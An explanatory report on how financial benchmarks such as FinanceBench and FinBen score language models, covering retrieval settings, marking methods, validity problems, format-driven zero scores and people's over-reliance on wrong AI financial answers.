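# Financial benchmarks for language models and over-reliance on AI financial answers: what the evidence shows

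## How a financial benchmark produces a score, and what over-reliance means

A financial benchmark is a fixed set of tasks about companies, markets or personal money, together with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to score and compare language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in reply to text. Some benchmarks cover one kind of task. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) asks questions about filings, the reports that listed companies must publish. Others are broader, such as FinBen, which combines 36 datasets on tasks from information extraction to forecasting, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). The score is usually a percentage. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests in decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International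 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A benchmark score does not measure what people do with a model's answers. A saver who receives a wrong pension figure may check it, ignore it or act on it. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow an AI answer that is wrong. Two questions therefore need separate evidence: how well a benchmark score predicts performance in real use, and what people without financial training do when an answer is wrong.

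### One question, from the filing to the percentage

One FinanceBench question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in its 2022 financial year, in millions of US dollars. Cost of goods sold is what a company spent to produce the goods it sold. The benchmark's makers treat $63,078 million as the correct answer, called the reference answer. They also stored the supporting passage and its page number so that anyone can check the figure.

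Islam and colleagues recruited people with training in finance to write questions, many of them treasury analysts, junior analysts or holders of business degrees. Some wrote questions by hand. For questions about plain figures, two annotators copied standard items from companies' financial statements, and a program put the items into question templates with varied wording. Companies do not all label their accounts alike, so the annotators recorded an item only where one or more lines in a statement clearly represented it. The test therefore involves a good deal of human judgement before any model is tested. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) required more of its question writers. Experts with experience at large investment banks supplied the question, the answer, the source documents and a step-by-step solution, and a different expert then checked the calculations.

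The tester next chooses what the model gets to see. In a closed-book test, the model receives only the question, so any figure it produces comes from its training. In an open-book test, the tester also supplies documents or lets the system search for them. This is difficult because the documents are long. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the filings behind FinanceBench's 150 public questions average about 143 pages, and the Boeing figure appears on very few of them.

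A tester can paste the whole filing into the prompt if it fits. The usual alternative is retrieval, in which the system searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. In a common version, software cuts the filings into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The store may contain only Boeing's 2022 report or every filing in the benchmark. With the larger store, the search can easily return Boeing's costs for 2021 or another manufacturer's costs.

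Testers can also use an oracle setting, which removes the search step by giving the model the page that contains the evidence. Islam and colleagues call this setting unrealistic and include it only for reference, but it helps diagnose errors, because any that remain must come from reading, reasoning or calculation.

Newer tests often give the question to an agent, a language model that works in many steps and uses tools. An agent might search for the filing, open it, run a few lines of code to compute a ratio, and go back if the result looks odd. The harness is the software, tools and instructions that the model runs within. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains that a test of an agent scores the model and the harness together. A ranking that lists only model names therefore leaves out part of what produced the scores. Researchers can hold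 one fixed and vary the other. *Bad Genius* (2026), for example, used FinanceBench questions to compare harnesses around a single model, GPT-5.4.

Suppose the model's answer is "about $63.1 billion". A program that looks for the exact characters of the reference answer will mark this wrong, but a person would probably mark it right. The human markers in Islam and colleagues' study accepted billions in place of millions, as well as very small rounding errors. They sorted replies into correct answers, incorrect answers and failures to answer, where the model's reply was that it lacked the information. They counted a reply as incorrect if its reasoning contradicted the evidence, even when the figure was right.

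Exact matching is cheap and gives the same result every time, and Anthropic considers it adequate for a question about one company's quarterly revenue. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the marking. Human markers cope better with varied wording but are slow and expensive, so many testers now use a model judge, a language model that reads the reply and marks it. This is somewhat circular, because the judge is the same kind of system as the model being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, therefore recommends checking automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

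Some questions have no single correct wording to check an answer against. To grade an answer on whether Boeing is a capital-intensive business, the marker needs a rubric, which is a list of separate points that earn or lose credit. One point might require a comparison of capital spending with revenue, and another might require figures from the right year. The score can depend heavily on how the points are combined. An answer that satisfies four of five equally weighted points scores 80% with proportional credit, but zero under all-pass marking, which counts an answer as right only if every required point is present and correct.

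The last step is a division. With $c$ correct answers to $n$ questions,

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{c}{n},$$

so a model with 120 correct answers out of 150 scores 80%. Much disappears in that division. The other 30 replies might all be confident wrong figures, or they might all be admissions that the model could not find the number; the score is 80% either way. For someone about to use the answer the difference is large, and Islam and colleagues argue that a refusal is the better failure because it creates less misplaced trust.

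Scores also depend on repetition, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In Anthropic's example, a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The questions are also only a sample of all possible questions. A score of 80% on 150 questions has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points in each direction, so a lead of two or three points over another model may mean very little. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

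### What the percentage stands for

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In the Boeing case, the task is answering questions about filings and the metric is the share of correct answers. The phenomenon is less clear, and might be "finding figures in company reports" or the much broader "financial analysis". Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

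The Boeing question shows how construct validity can fail. Boeing's accounts are public, so a model's training data may contain the figure or even the benchmark question itself. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. The model can then answer correctly from memory, although the question was meant to test reading. A model can also find the right figure but lose points because it puts the figure in a sentence and the scoring program accepts only an exact match.

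Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the work it is meant to represent. Islam and colleagues put great weight on it. They criticised earlier financial question sets as too remote from analysts' daily work, and told their own annotators to ask things an analyst would want to know. They concede that their format is still limited, because each item is a single question with a single answer, whereas analysts tend to ask a series of questions and adjust them as the replies come in.

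Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one aspect of construct validity, but it helps to separate them because a test can have either without the other. An analyst might well want Boeing's cost of goods sold, but a correct closed-book answer may reflect only memory. Arithmetic problems based on invented balance sheets could measure calculation very accurately without resembling anyone's job.

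Islam and colleagues meant their questions to be clear-cut, as a minimum standard of performance. A model that cannot reliably look up a cost figure is plainly not ready for an analyst's work, but success on these questions does not show that a model is ready, because the test leaves out the harder parts of the job.

### From the test to the person asking

A benchmark score describes a model under set conditions. The FinanceBench testers sent questions to the models through programming interfaces, with default instructions and random variation set close to zero. A member of the public who opens an app is using what Bengio and colleagues call a system, which is one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The app may add web search, content filters and instructions that the user never sees, and its maker can change any of these after the test.

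Benchmark questions also differ from the ones users ask. A benchmark item names the company, the year and the unit, while a user is more likely to type something like "is Boeing doing ok, would it be mad to put my savings in it". The answer to that question isn't a figure, and it depends on facts about the user that the model doesn't have. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which even small changes in wording, such as paraphrases or new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

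The purpose of a question can also change the reply. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models the same statistics and asked for either academic scrutiny or practical recommendations. When asked for recommendations, the models warned far less often that the data could not prove cause and effect. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI rather than household money, so the result does not carry over directly, but people who ask about their savings nearly always want practical advice.

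A benchmark's grader checks a model's response against an answer sheet, which the person asking a financial question does not have. An analyst who receives a wrong cost figure can open the filing, and may have a colleague who reads the draft. Someone choosing a mortgage often has neither the document nor the training to notice that a number is off. Kearns remarks that users do not really care how a system does on a particular mathematics benchmark; they care whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, also cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

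### Automation bias and the forms of reliance

Psychologists studied trust in machines long before chatbots. Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks, using systems without AI, found that this bias leads to two kinds of error.

A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as when a chatbot overstates the yearly limit on tax-free savings and a saver pays in more than the law allows. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, a borrower pastes a loan agreement into a chatbot and asks whether anything looks unusual, the reply doesn't mention a steep early-repayment charge, and the borrower signs. Benchmarks built from direct questions are poorly suited to catching omissions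 because each question already points to the thing to find, whereas the borrower didn't know there was a charge to ask about. A rubric can penalise an omission, but only if its author thought to list the missing point.

According to Bengio and colleagues, people may fall into these errors because they overlook cues that something is wrong, or because they regard the system as a better judge than themselves. Okumura, summarising earlier reviews, adds that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their attention is under strain. Language models also explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible, and they keep the same assured tone across subjects, so a user without specialist knowledge has little basis for judging the advice.

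Automation bias is a tendency, but whether it was a mistake to trust a particular answer depends on whether that answer was correct. Researchers use three other terms to describe these individual cases.

- **Over-reliance** is following an AI answer in a case where it is wrong. A traveller reads in a chatbot's reply that a home insurance policy covers a laptop abroad, buys no travel cover, and has to replace a stolen laptop out of pocket.
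- **Under-reliance** is rejecting an AI answer in a case where it is right. A chatbot correctly advises someone with £2,000 in savings at 4% to pay off a £2,000 card debt at 25%. The person distrusts the advice and leaves things as they are, at a cost of roughly £420 over a year.
- **Appropriate reliance** is following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A saver accepts a chatbot's correct account of how a fixed-rate bond works, but looks up the rate on the bank's own page, finds that the chatbot's figure is out of date, and uses the bank's.

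None of these terms refers to how much a person trusts a system. Someone who follows every answer will do well if the system is always right, but will over-rely on it if it is sometimes wrong. To measure reliance, experimenters therefore have to show people both right and wrong answers, and they have formulas for comparing how people respond to each.

The share of users' decisions that rest on an error depends on how often the system is wrong and how often users follow its wrong answers. A benchmark score measures only the first. Suppose one system is wrong in 5% of cases and its users follow 90% of its wrong answers, so 4.5% of all their decisions rest on an error. Another system is wrong in 10% of cases, but its users catch 70% of the errors, perhaps because it shows its sources clearly. Only 3% of their decisions rest on an error, even though this system would score lower on a benchmark.

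The evidence comes from several kinds of work. Benchmark scores come from question sets about filings and from broader collections of financial tasks. Audits check the reference answers and the marking. Agent tests and trading tests are closer to professional work, while tests of consumer chatbots use ordinary people's questions about money. Experiments record what people do when given right and wrong answers. Surveys, field data and reported losses cover use outside the laboratory, and financial firms and regulators check systems already in use.

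## Question sets about company filings: FinanceBench

Before FinanceBench, the main question sets about company accounts supplied the material needed to answer each question, so a model did not have to search for it. FinQA (2021) has more than 8,000 questions and answers from financial experts. TAT-QA (2021) has 16,552 questions on the tables and text of 182 company reports. ConvFinQA (2022) groups its questions into 3,892 conversations, in which a later question can depend on an earlier answer. In all three, the material is a short extract, usually a table with some text around it, and the questions require arithmetic, according to *LEDGER* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of full annual reports.

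Analysts have to find the relevant extract in a filing themselves. Islam and colleagues, most of whom worked at the language model evaluation company Patronus AI, thought a useful test had to include that search. They built FinanceBench as an open-book test on whole filings and ran the same questions under several conditions, from no documents to the exact page with the evidence. The results vary so much between conditions that a FinanceBench score means little unless the reader knows which condition the tester used.

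### How the team built the questions

FinanceBench has 10,231 entries about 40 companies publicly traded in the United States, including Boeing, Netflix and Walmart. It draws on 361 filings from 2015 to 2023. Three quarters of these are annual reports (10-Ks), which supply 93% of the questions. The other filings are quarterly reports, announcements of major events and earnings releases.

The smallest group has 925 entries, which come from asking 25 standard questions about each of 37 of the companies. One asks whether the company paid a dividend in the last year, and another asks whether its operating margin has been steady. When a question made no sense for a company, such as one about gross margin at a financial services firm, the annotators said so in the answer and gave a short reason.

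Annotators wrote another 1,323 questions, each for one particular company and report. They were told to prefer questions that took some reasoning, rather than plain look-ups. Islam and colleagues later reviewed the test sample and found that many of these questions needed only a look-up.

A program generated the remaining 7,983 questions, 78% of the benchmark, from templates and items that annotators had copied out of the accounts. The annotators copied up to 18 items per company and year, such as revenue and net income, and the program also combined these into ratios. Some questions are simple, such as one asking for Amazon's operating income for 2019. Others need two financial statements. One asks for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation, from the cash flow statement, as a percentage of revenue, from the income statement. Because the program reused each item, one copying error could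 make several reference answers wrong.

FinanceBench's quality control was serious but covered only some of the work. Five of the 20 annotators left early because their work was poor, and the team discarded it. A senior analyst checked roughly 10 to 20% of each person's output every week, and at the end the team reviewed about a tenth of the questions that did not come from templates. Most reference answers therefore probably rest on one person's reading of the filing, and later audits have found mistakes in financial datasets of this kind.

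Marking 10,231 answers by hand for every model would have taken too long, so Islam and colleagues drew and published a sample of 150 questions, 50 of each type. Nearly every FinanceBench score since then is based on this open sample. Template questions make up only a third of the sample, compared with 78% of the full benchmark. The sample is also narrower, citing 84 filings from 32 companies according to the count in *Bad Genius*.

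*KARL* (2026), a study by the software company Databricks of how to train search agents, split the filings in FinanceBench's open sample into 53,399 pages. The evidence for a question took up only 1.2 of those pages on average.

### One model under five conditions

Islam and colleagues tested four models in November 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They ran 16 combinations of model and setting and marked all 2,400 answers by hand. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in every setting, so its results show how much the test conditions alone can change a score. The last column is calculated from the published counts and excludes refusals.

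| What GPT-4-Turbo had to work with | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone (closed book) | 9% | 3% | 88% | 74% |
| Search over all the filings | 19% | 13% | 68% | 59% |
| Search over the right filing only | 50% | 11% | 39% | 82% |
| The whole filing in the prompt | 79% | 17% | 4% | 82% |
| The evidence page (oracle) | 85% | 15% | 0% | 85% |

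The closed-book row in the original contains a misprint. Its counts of 14 correct, 5 wrong and 126 refused add up to 145, but the model received 150 questions. The column total implies 131 refusals, which also fits the printed percentages better.

GPT-4-Turbo mostly declined to answer when given only the question, so in 2023 memory contributed little. Searching all of the roughly 360 filings raised the score to just 19%. Restricting the search to the one filing that contained the answer raised it to 50%, with the same model, questions and search software.

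Putting the whole filing into the prompt removed the need to search it and brought the score to 79%. Some filings exceeded GPT-4-Turbo's limit of about 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). Islam and colleagues cut those off after the first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens, reasoning that nearly all the questions concerned earlier parts of the document. The method was also slow and expensive at the time, and they did not expect firms to use it much.

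GPT-4-Turbo got 22 of the 150 questions wrong even when it was given the evidence page. Some of these may be disputes about the reference answer rather than model errors. The model scored 85% with the evidence page and 19% with all filings in one store. This 66-point gap in 2023 is a rough measure of how much accuracy a system loses because it fails to find the right passage.

Of the question types, the template questions were generally the hardest when the model depended on a search, but GPT-4-Turbo did best on them when it had the whole filing. Many of them need figures from different statements, and a search that returns only a few passages can miss one. The standard questions were easier because a model can often identify a company's industry, for example, without the report.

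### Wrong answers and refusals

Islam and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system "incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81% of questions". This figure is accurate, but it combines two very different outcomes, since 20 of the 121 failures were wrong answers and 101 were refusals. Someone using that system would have found it nearly useless and soon looked elsewhere for answers. The system would have given them a wrong answer about one time in eight.

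Llama 2, a model from Meta, had the same score as GPT-4-Turbo in the same setting, with 29 correct answers out of 150. But it refused only 17 questions and answered 104 incorrectly. GPT-4-Turbo was right on 59% of the questions it answered, compared with 22% for Llama 2. The two models would tie in a ranking by percentage correct, but a person who believed every answer would have accepted five times as many wrong ones from Llama 2.

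A better score can come with more wrong answers. When GPT-4-Turbo had the whole filing instead of a search within it, refusals fell from 58 to 6. Correct answers rose by 43, and wrong answers rose by 9, from 17 to 26. Among the questions it answered, the share it got right did not change. Having the whole filing is plainly better for an analyst who checks each figure against the filing. The choice is harder for someone who checks nothing, because they get more right answers but also more wrong ones, and can't tell which are which.

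Many of the wrong answers would have been hard to spot. Islam and colleagues describe false replies that looked coherent and well argued, sometimes with long calculations. Some refusals were useful because the model explained where to find the figure it could not give, or how to work it out, but these still counted as failures under the marking rule.

Every FinanceBench question has a reference answer, so a refusal never earns credit. *Show Your Work* (2026) tests models on figures from recent filings, showing them three pages and requiring a word-for-word quotation as evidence. For 45 of its questions, the figure is on none of the pages and the correct response is "not found". A model that always gives a number will fail all 45, but on FinanceBench it loses no points by doing so and occasionally gains one.

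### Prompt order and sampling error

The order of the prompt also mattered. In the main tests, the filing came before the question. When the question came first, GPT-4-Turbo's score with the whole filing dropped from about 78% to 25%, and Claude 2's from 76% to 37%. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models failed to retain the question over thousands of tokens of accounts. With a single evidence page, the order made little difference, and GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first (89% against 85%).

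This was a weakness of 2023 models and may well have disappeared since. Still, a detail that results tables rarely include lowered the score by 53 points, more than the difference between searching one filing and searching all of them.

Chance matters less than this, but it limits finer comparisons. For a score of 79% on 150 questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{150}} \approx 0.065,$$

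or about 6.5 percentage points either way, which gives a range from roughly 72% to 85%. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Claude 2 with the whole filing, 118 correct answers against 114, is far too small to rank the two. The ten-question gap between the whole filing and the oracle page is also uncertain, although a comparison question by question would be more precise than one between totals. The jump from 19% to 50% is 46 questions and leaves no such doubt.

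The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a large pool. This assumption is generous, because the sample includes each of the 25 standard questions twice, for different companies. A model that misunderstands one may well fail both times.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are out of date, and the highest published figure now comes from a vendor. VectifyAI's *Mafin2.5-FinanceBench* (2025) reports 98.7% on the open sample, or 148 of the 150 questions, with all the documents in a single database. The company's system uses PageIndex, a method in which the model reads a filing's table of contents and decides which sections to open. VectifyAI obtained the same score with GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 as the underlying model. Human experts decided the mark where a question was ambiguous, had several valid answers or seemed invalid. That is reasonable when the reference answer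 is faulty, but it means that the company selling the product organised the rulings on disputed cases.

Microsoft researchers tested an agent on the same questions in *AgenticRAG*. The agent can search the collection, look for keywords within a document and open it at a chosen line, and it repeats these steps until it has enough to answer. A model graded the answers and people reviewed the results. *RIT-RAG*, by Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues at IBM (2026), compared seven retrieval methods, including PageIndex and its own new method. The new method searches all the text, then shows the model where the matches fall in each filing's table of contents so that the model can choose what to read. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers.

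*FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) returned to the simplest method, giving a long-context model the full annual report. The study also used a model as judge, but this one rated correctness from 1 to 5, and the researchers separately counted the answers it rated fully correct.

| Test | What the system did | Marking | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VectifyAI | PageIndex-based system, one database | Experts rule on disputed questions | 98.7% |
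| *AgenticRAG* | Read the evidence page (oracle) | Model judge and manual review | 94% |
| *AgenticRAG* | Agent searched 84 filings | Model judge and manual review | 92% |
| *AgenticRAG* | Plain retrieval | Model judge and manual review | 24% |
| Pulivarthi and colleagues | Their own method, 364 filings | Model judge | 84–87% |
| Pulivarthi and colleagues | Agent with repeated search, 364 filings | Model judge | 74–81% |
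| Pulivarthi and colleagues | PageIndex, 364 filings | Model judge | 66–77% |
| Pulivarthi and colleagues | Plain retrieval, 364 filings | Model judge | 41–49% |
| Chi and colleagues | Read the whole annual report | Model judge, fully correct only | 45% |

Most of the progress since 2023 has come from better search. Plain retrieval, in which the model answers from a few passages fetched once, still fails on more than half the questions, even with recent models. Pulivarthi and colleagues show that it fails because it misses much of the evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the five retrieved passages contained only about 35% of the evidence that annotators had marked. When the same model could search repeatedly, it read 71% of that evidence, and its score rose from 41% to 74%. In *AgenticRAG*, the agent came within two points of the oracle score. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gap between the oracle score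 and the score when searching all filings was 66 points.

That two-point gap probably makes the method look better than it is, because Microsoft's collection held only the 84 filings that the open questions cite. Pulivarthi and colleagues at IBM indexed all 364 filings in the public collection, including 280 that those questions don't cite and that could mislead the model. GPT-5-mini scored 92% as Microsoft's agent, but between 76% and 81% in IBM's test with ordinary repeated search. The two agents had different tools and different judges, so the larger collection may not explain the whole difference, but a firm's own archive will be more like the larger collection.

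PageIndex's scores differ even more, at 98.7% in a test by its maker, VectifyAI, and between 66% and 77% in IBM's. PageIndex navigates one document at a time, so Pulivarthi and colleagues at IBM had to add a step that picks the filing. If that step picks the wrong one, the model cannot switch to another. VectifyAI's commercial system may choose documents better. It also ran on different models, and human experts settled the disputed questions in its test. IBM's researchers were testing PageIndex as a rival to their own method. The two results are compatible, but the lower one is better evidence of what a buyer would get from setting up the published method on a large collection.

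Chi and colleagues report 45%, compared with 79% in 2023, although the model had the whole filing in both cases. The difference probably comes from the marking, since newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at reading accounts. An answer with the right conclusion but a missing detail can pass a human marker who is looking for the correct figure and still fall short of full marks from a strict judge. The two figures therefore don't show whether models have improved since 2023. Chi and colleagues take their result as evidence that planned retrieval beats reading the whole document. Within their study it does, as their own system averaged up to 3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for the model given the whole filing.

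*Auditable by Construction* (2026) warns about such comparisons for its own results, which were low in every condition. It used a small open model with 8 billion parameters and a cautious exact-match scorer, while the published results it cites come from much larger models and human marking. It also used a small pool of evidence extracted in advance, which made the search easier than in the original test. These choices all affect the score, but not all in the same direction.

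### What a score near 100% leaves open

The oracle result of 94% is good evidence that a current model, given the right page of a large American company's accounts, can nearly always read off a figure or compute a ratio from it. The three models in IBM's test, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are all small and cheap to run, so the strongest models now available would probably do better.

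At this level, the open sample is of little further use for comparing systems, since the difference between 92% and 94% is three questions. Islam and colleagues accept that some reference answers are valid but contestable because they depend on an analyst's assumptions, and VectifyAI suspects that some are wrong. Only nine failures remain, so a few bad reference answers could account for a large part of them.

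The questions and their answers have also been public since 2023. Later models may have seen them in training, and developers can tune a system until it does well on these 150 questions in particular. *Bad Genius* guards against such tuning by setting aside 45 questions in advance for a final check after all tuning is done. This makes the final score less precise, since 80% on 45 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points. A new closed-book run would help with the problem of exposure in training by showing how many questions a current model can answer from memory. Neither *AgenticRAG* nor Pulivarthi and colleagues include one in their main results, and the 9% from 2023 is not a substitute.

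Both studies also report their main results as a single percentage correct. The 2023 FinanceBench results showed that GPT-4-Turbo mostly refused to answer and Llama 2 mostly made up answers, but the main results of *AgenticRAG* don't separate refusals from made-up answers in the 8% that failed. Ordinary users would want that breakdown, especially since a long run of correct answers gives them little reason to check the next one.

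A high score may also not carry over to a product because of cost. Microsoft's agent used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. In IBM's test with Claude Haiku 4.5, plain retrieval cost 0.4 cents per question and the best method cost 13.3 cents, after a one-off $773 to prepare the filings. Companies therefore have a motive to use the cheaper method where they can. Microsoft's researchers describe trial deployments in which a switch sends complex questions to the agent and simple ones to traditional retrieval for speed. Simple questions are presumably easier than the FinanceBench average, so traditional retrieval's 24% would be too low an estimate for them. But the person asking can't tell which method was used, and the 92% applies only to the agent.

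Islam and colleagues described further limits in 2023, and better scores have not removed any of them. The benchmark uses a single-question format. It draws on public filings of listed companies, which are audited and tend to be well written, whereas some analysts also use private documents. No question compares two companies, and some questions are so simple that most models can answer them without any source. *KARL* argues more broadly that benchmarks such as FinanceBench "only capture a limited slice" of what a search agent has to do. None of the 10,231 questions concerns a household's mortgage, pension or tax return.

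Other researchers have begun to fill some of these gaps. The University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind* describes a test with 2,878 questions on 480 annual reports from companies around the world. According to the university, none of the reports was in the models' training data, so the models had to find the answers in the documents. The best of eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 91.6% correctly. High scores on filings therefore extend beyond American companies and questions that have been public for years. Several of the newer benchmarks that *FrontierFinance* (2026) cites give agents longer research tasks rather than single questions.

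## Collections of many financial tasks: FinBen

FinanceBench covers one activity, answering questions about filings. Xie, Han and colleagues (2024), a large group of computer scientists and finance researchers, tried to cover financial work as a whole in *FinBen*. The June version has 36 datasets for 24 tasks, which range from spotting company names in a contract to buying and selling shares. The first version, *The FinBen* (2024), had 35 datasets in February. The version presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year has 42, because it adds six in Spanish.

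The group made only three of FinBen's 36 datasets, which contain about a tenth of the test items. The rest came from earlier research, partly through *PIXIU* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2023), a smaller benchmark by several of the same people. Many of the older datasets were not made for chatbots, so experts had to turn them into prompts. The German credit data, for example, date from 1994 and describe 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes each. FinBen presents each customer as a short text with an instruction to reply "good" or "bad". In its own runs, the group gave the model no worked examples beforehand, which is known as zero-shot testing.

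Reusing existing datasets is an efficient way to build a broad test. But each dataset still reflects its original purpose, which was rarely to test whether a chatbot gives people good answers.

### The seven areas

The June version sorts its datasets into seven areas.

| Area | Datasets | One of the tasks | Required reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 7 | Find the people, organisations and places named in a financial agreement | A list of names and types |
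| Textual analysis | 10 | Judge a passage from a central bank's release | "Hawkish" (for tighter monetary policy), "dovish" (for looser) or "neutral" |
| Question answering | 4 | Answer a question about EU rules on derivatives | Free text |
| Text generation | 2 | Condense a financial news article | A short summary |
| Risk management | 9 | Judge a bank customer from 20 attributes | "Good" or "bad" |
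| Forecasting | 3 | Predict a share's closing price from past prices and tweets | "Rise" or "fall" |
| Decision-making | 1 | Trade a share over time, using prices, news and filings | "Buy", "sell" or "hold" |

The 254 derivatives questions come closest to real work. They are drawn from guidance by the EU's markets regulator, and a compliance officer might well need the answers. Summarising news is also everyday work for analysts and journalists. Spotting names and labelling central bank text as hawkish or dovish are more like single steps inside a piece of software. An economist would read the bank's whole statement and compare it with the previous one to judge its stance.

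Credit scoring and fraud detection are also real jobs, but banks do them differently from the way FinBen tests them. A bank fits a statistical model to many past loans whose outcomes it knows, whereas a language model in FinBen sees one customer and no past outcomes. In two of the datasets, the model also can't tell what the data mean. The Australian credit data replace the original values with meaningless symbols to protect confidentiality, and one of the card-fraud datasets describes each payment by its amount and 28 numbers that a mathematical transformation has made impossible to interpret. Even an expert could not recognise fraud from such numbers without earlier cases to compare them with.

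Forecasting and trading are the areas most similar to what consumers ask about, since many people want to know whether a share will rise and whether to buy it, but the similarity is mostly in topic. Consumers seldom supply a table of prices and tweets, and the single word "rise" is a poor answer for someone thinking of investing their savings. The Spanish additions include 228 exam questions from EFPA, a European financial-planning body. These may be the closest FinBen gets to household finances. The best model in the main results table answered 38% of them correctly. None of the datasets includes a person describing their own debts, savings or pension and asking what to do.

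The areas also differ greatly in size. The test sets listed in the June version total about 54,700 items, and about 18,000 of them, a third, are risk-management cases that need only a one-word answer. An average over items would therefore depend heavily on results for credit and fraud tables and very little on results for derivatives rules.

### The 2024 results

The models in the 2024 tests have long been superseded, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Xie and colleagues tested 21 models for the NeurIPS version, including GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and several small models tuned for finance. GPT-4 did best at recognising names, with an F1 score of 0.83 on the financial agreements. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the names and invents fewer. On the Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news to be labelled positive, negative or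 neutral, GPT-4 scored 0.78, while FinMA, a small model trained on financial tasks, scored 0.88.

Even these strong results were not new. In an appendix to the June version, Xie and colleagues list earlier results from BERT-type models, which are much smaller than GPT-4 and are trained separately for each task. These models labelled between 86% and 92% of the PhraseBank sentences correctly, against 76% for GPT-4. On names they scored between 0.78 and 0.83. A firm that only wanted to sort news by sentiment in 2024 would therefore have had little reason to pay for GPT-4, whose advantage was that it could also attempt all the other tasks.

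Nearly every score was zero on four extraction tasks: identifying relations between companies and products, marking the words that state a cause and its effect, labeling the figures in a sentence, and working out which facts a sentence compares. No model in the main table scored above 0.03 on any of them. Each of the twelve models has the same score in the cause-and-effect row as in the comparison row, so one of these rows may be a copying error.

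GPT-4 and Gemini forecast share price movements only slightly better than chance. GPT-4 predicted the direction correctly in 54%, 52% and 57% of cases on the three datasets, and Gemini in 55%, 52% and 54%. Xie and colleagues conclude that language models lag behind traditional methods. The two models did lag behind the best traditional method in the paper's appendix, which reached 55%, 59% and 56%, but not behind logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, which reached 53%, 52% and 53%.

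Even the 57% is less impressive than it looks, because InternLM, a small Chinese model, got the same score on the same dataset with predictions that had a slightly negative correlation with actual price movements (−0.03). GPT-4's correlation was 0.02. A model can get a score like this by usually predicting whichever direction is more common. GPT-4 also came first in the trading simulation, but that type of test has its own problems.

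### When the format decides the score

On FinQA, the set of calculation questions about company reports, GPT-4 scored 63% and Gemini scored 0%. Gemini is very unlikely to have answered all 1,147 FinQA questions wrong, because it scored 43% on ConvFinQA, where similar questions build on one another.

GPT-4 and Gemini were tested on FinQA under different conditions. GPT-4's score came from an earlier study that put a few worked examples in the prompt, which would also have shown the model what an answer should look like. Gemini had no examples, and FinBen's instruction for FinQA is only to answer the question from the data. The marking program accepts only an exact match, and Gemini probably wrote sentences where a bare figure was needed. The 63-point gap therefore shows very little about which model was better at finance.

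The clearest case is ECTSum, a set of 495 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors. The task is to choose the sentences that belong in a summary. The prompt requires the model to reply with a row of zeros and ones instead of text, one digit per sentence, with a 1 for each sentence to keep. A valid reply for a transcript of 300 sentences has exactly 300 digits.

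Every model scored 0.00 on two of the three metrics, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the two texts by meaning. Most likely the scoring program found no usable summary in the replies, because readable English almost never gets a BERTScore of exactly zero. On news summaries, even the worst model in the main table had a BERTScore of 0.38. On the third metric, ten of the twelve models in the main table have the same score to two decimal places, which we would expect if the program had scored the same empty text ten times.

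The zeros show only that the models did not return the digits in a form that the program could use. Xie and colleagues take them as a sign that all models struggle to pick out sentences. That may be true, but this test does not establish it.

Similar failures appear elsewhere in the table. FinGPT, which its developers had tuned specifically for sentiment, scored 0.00 on the 970 PhraseBank sentences. Random guessing among three labels would get about a third of them right, so FinGPT must have given replies that the program did not recognise. FinMA did two tasks about people, organisations and places. It scored 0.69 when it had to list names with their types and 0.00 when it had to attach a code to every word. Its training may have included the first format. The four extraction tasks with scores near zero also have demanding formats. The cause-and-effect task, for example, requires the model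 to print every token with its label on a separate line.

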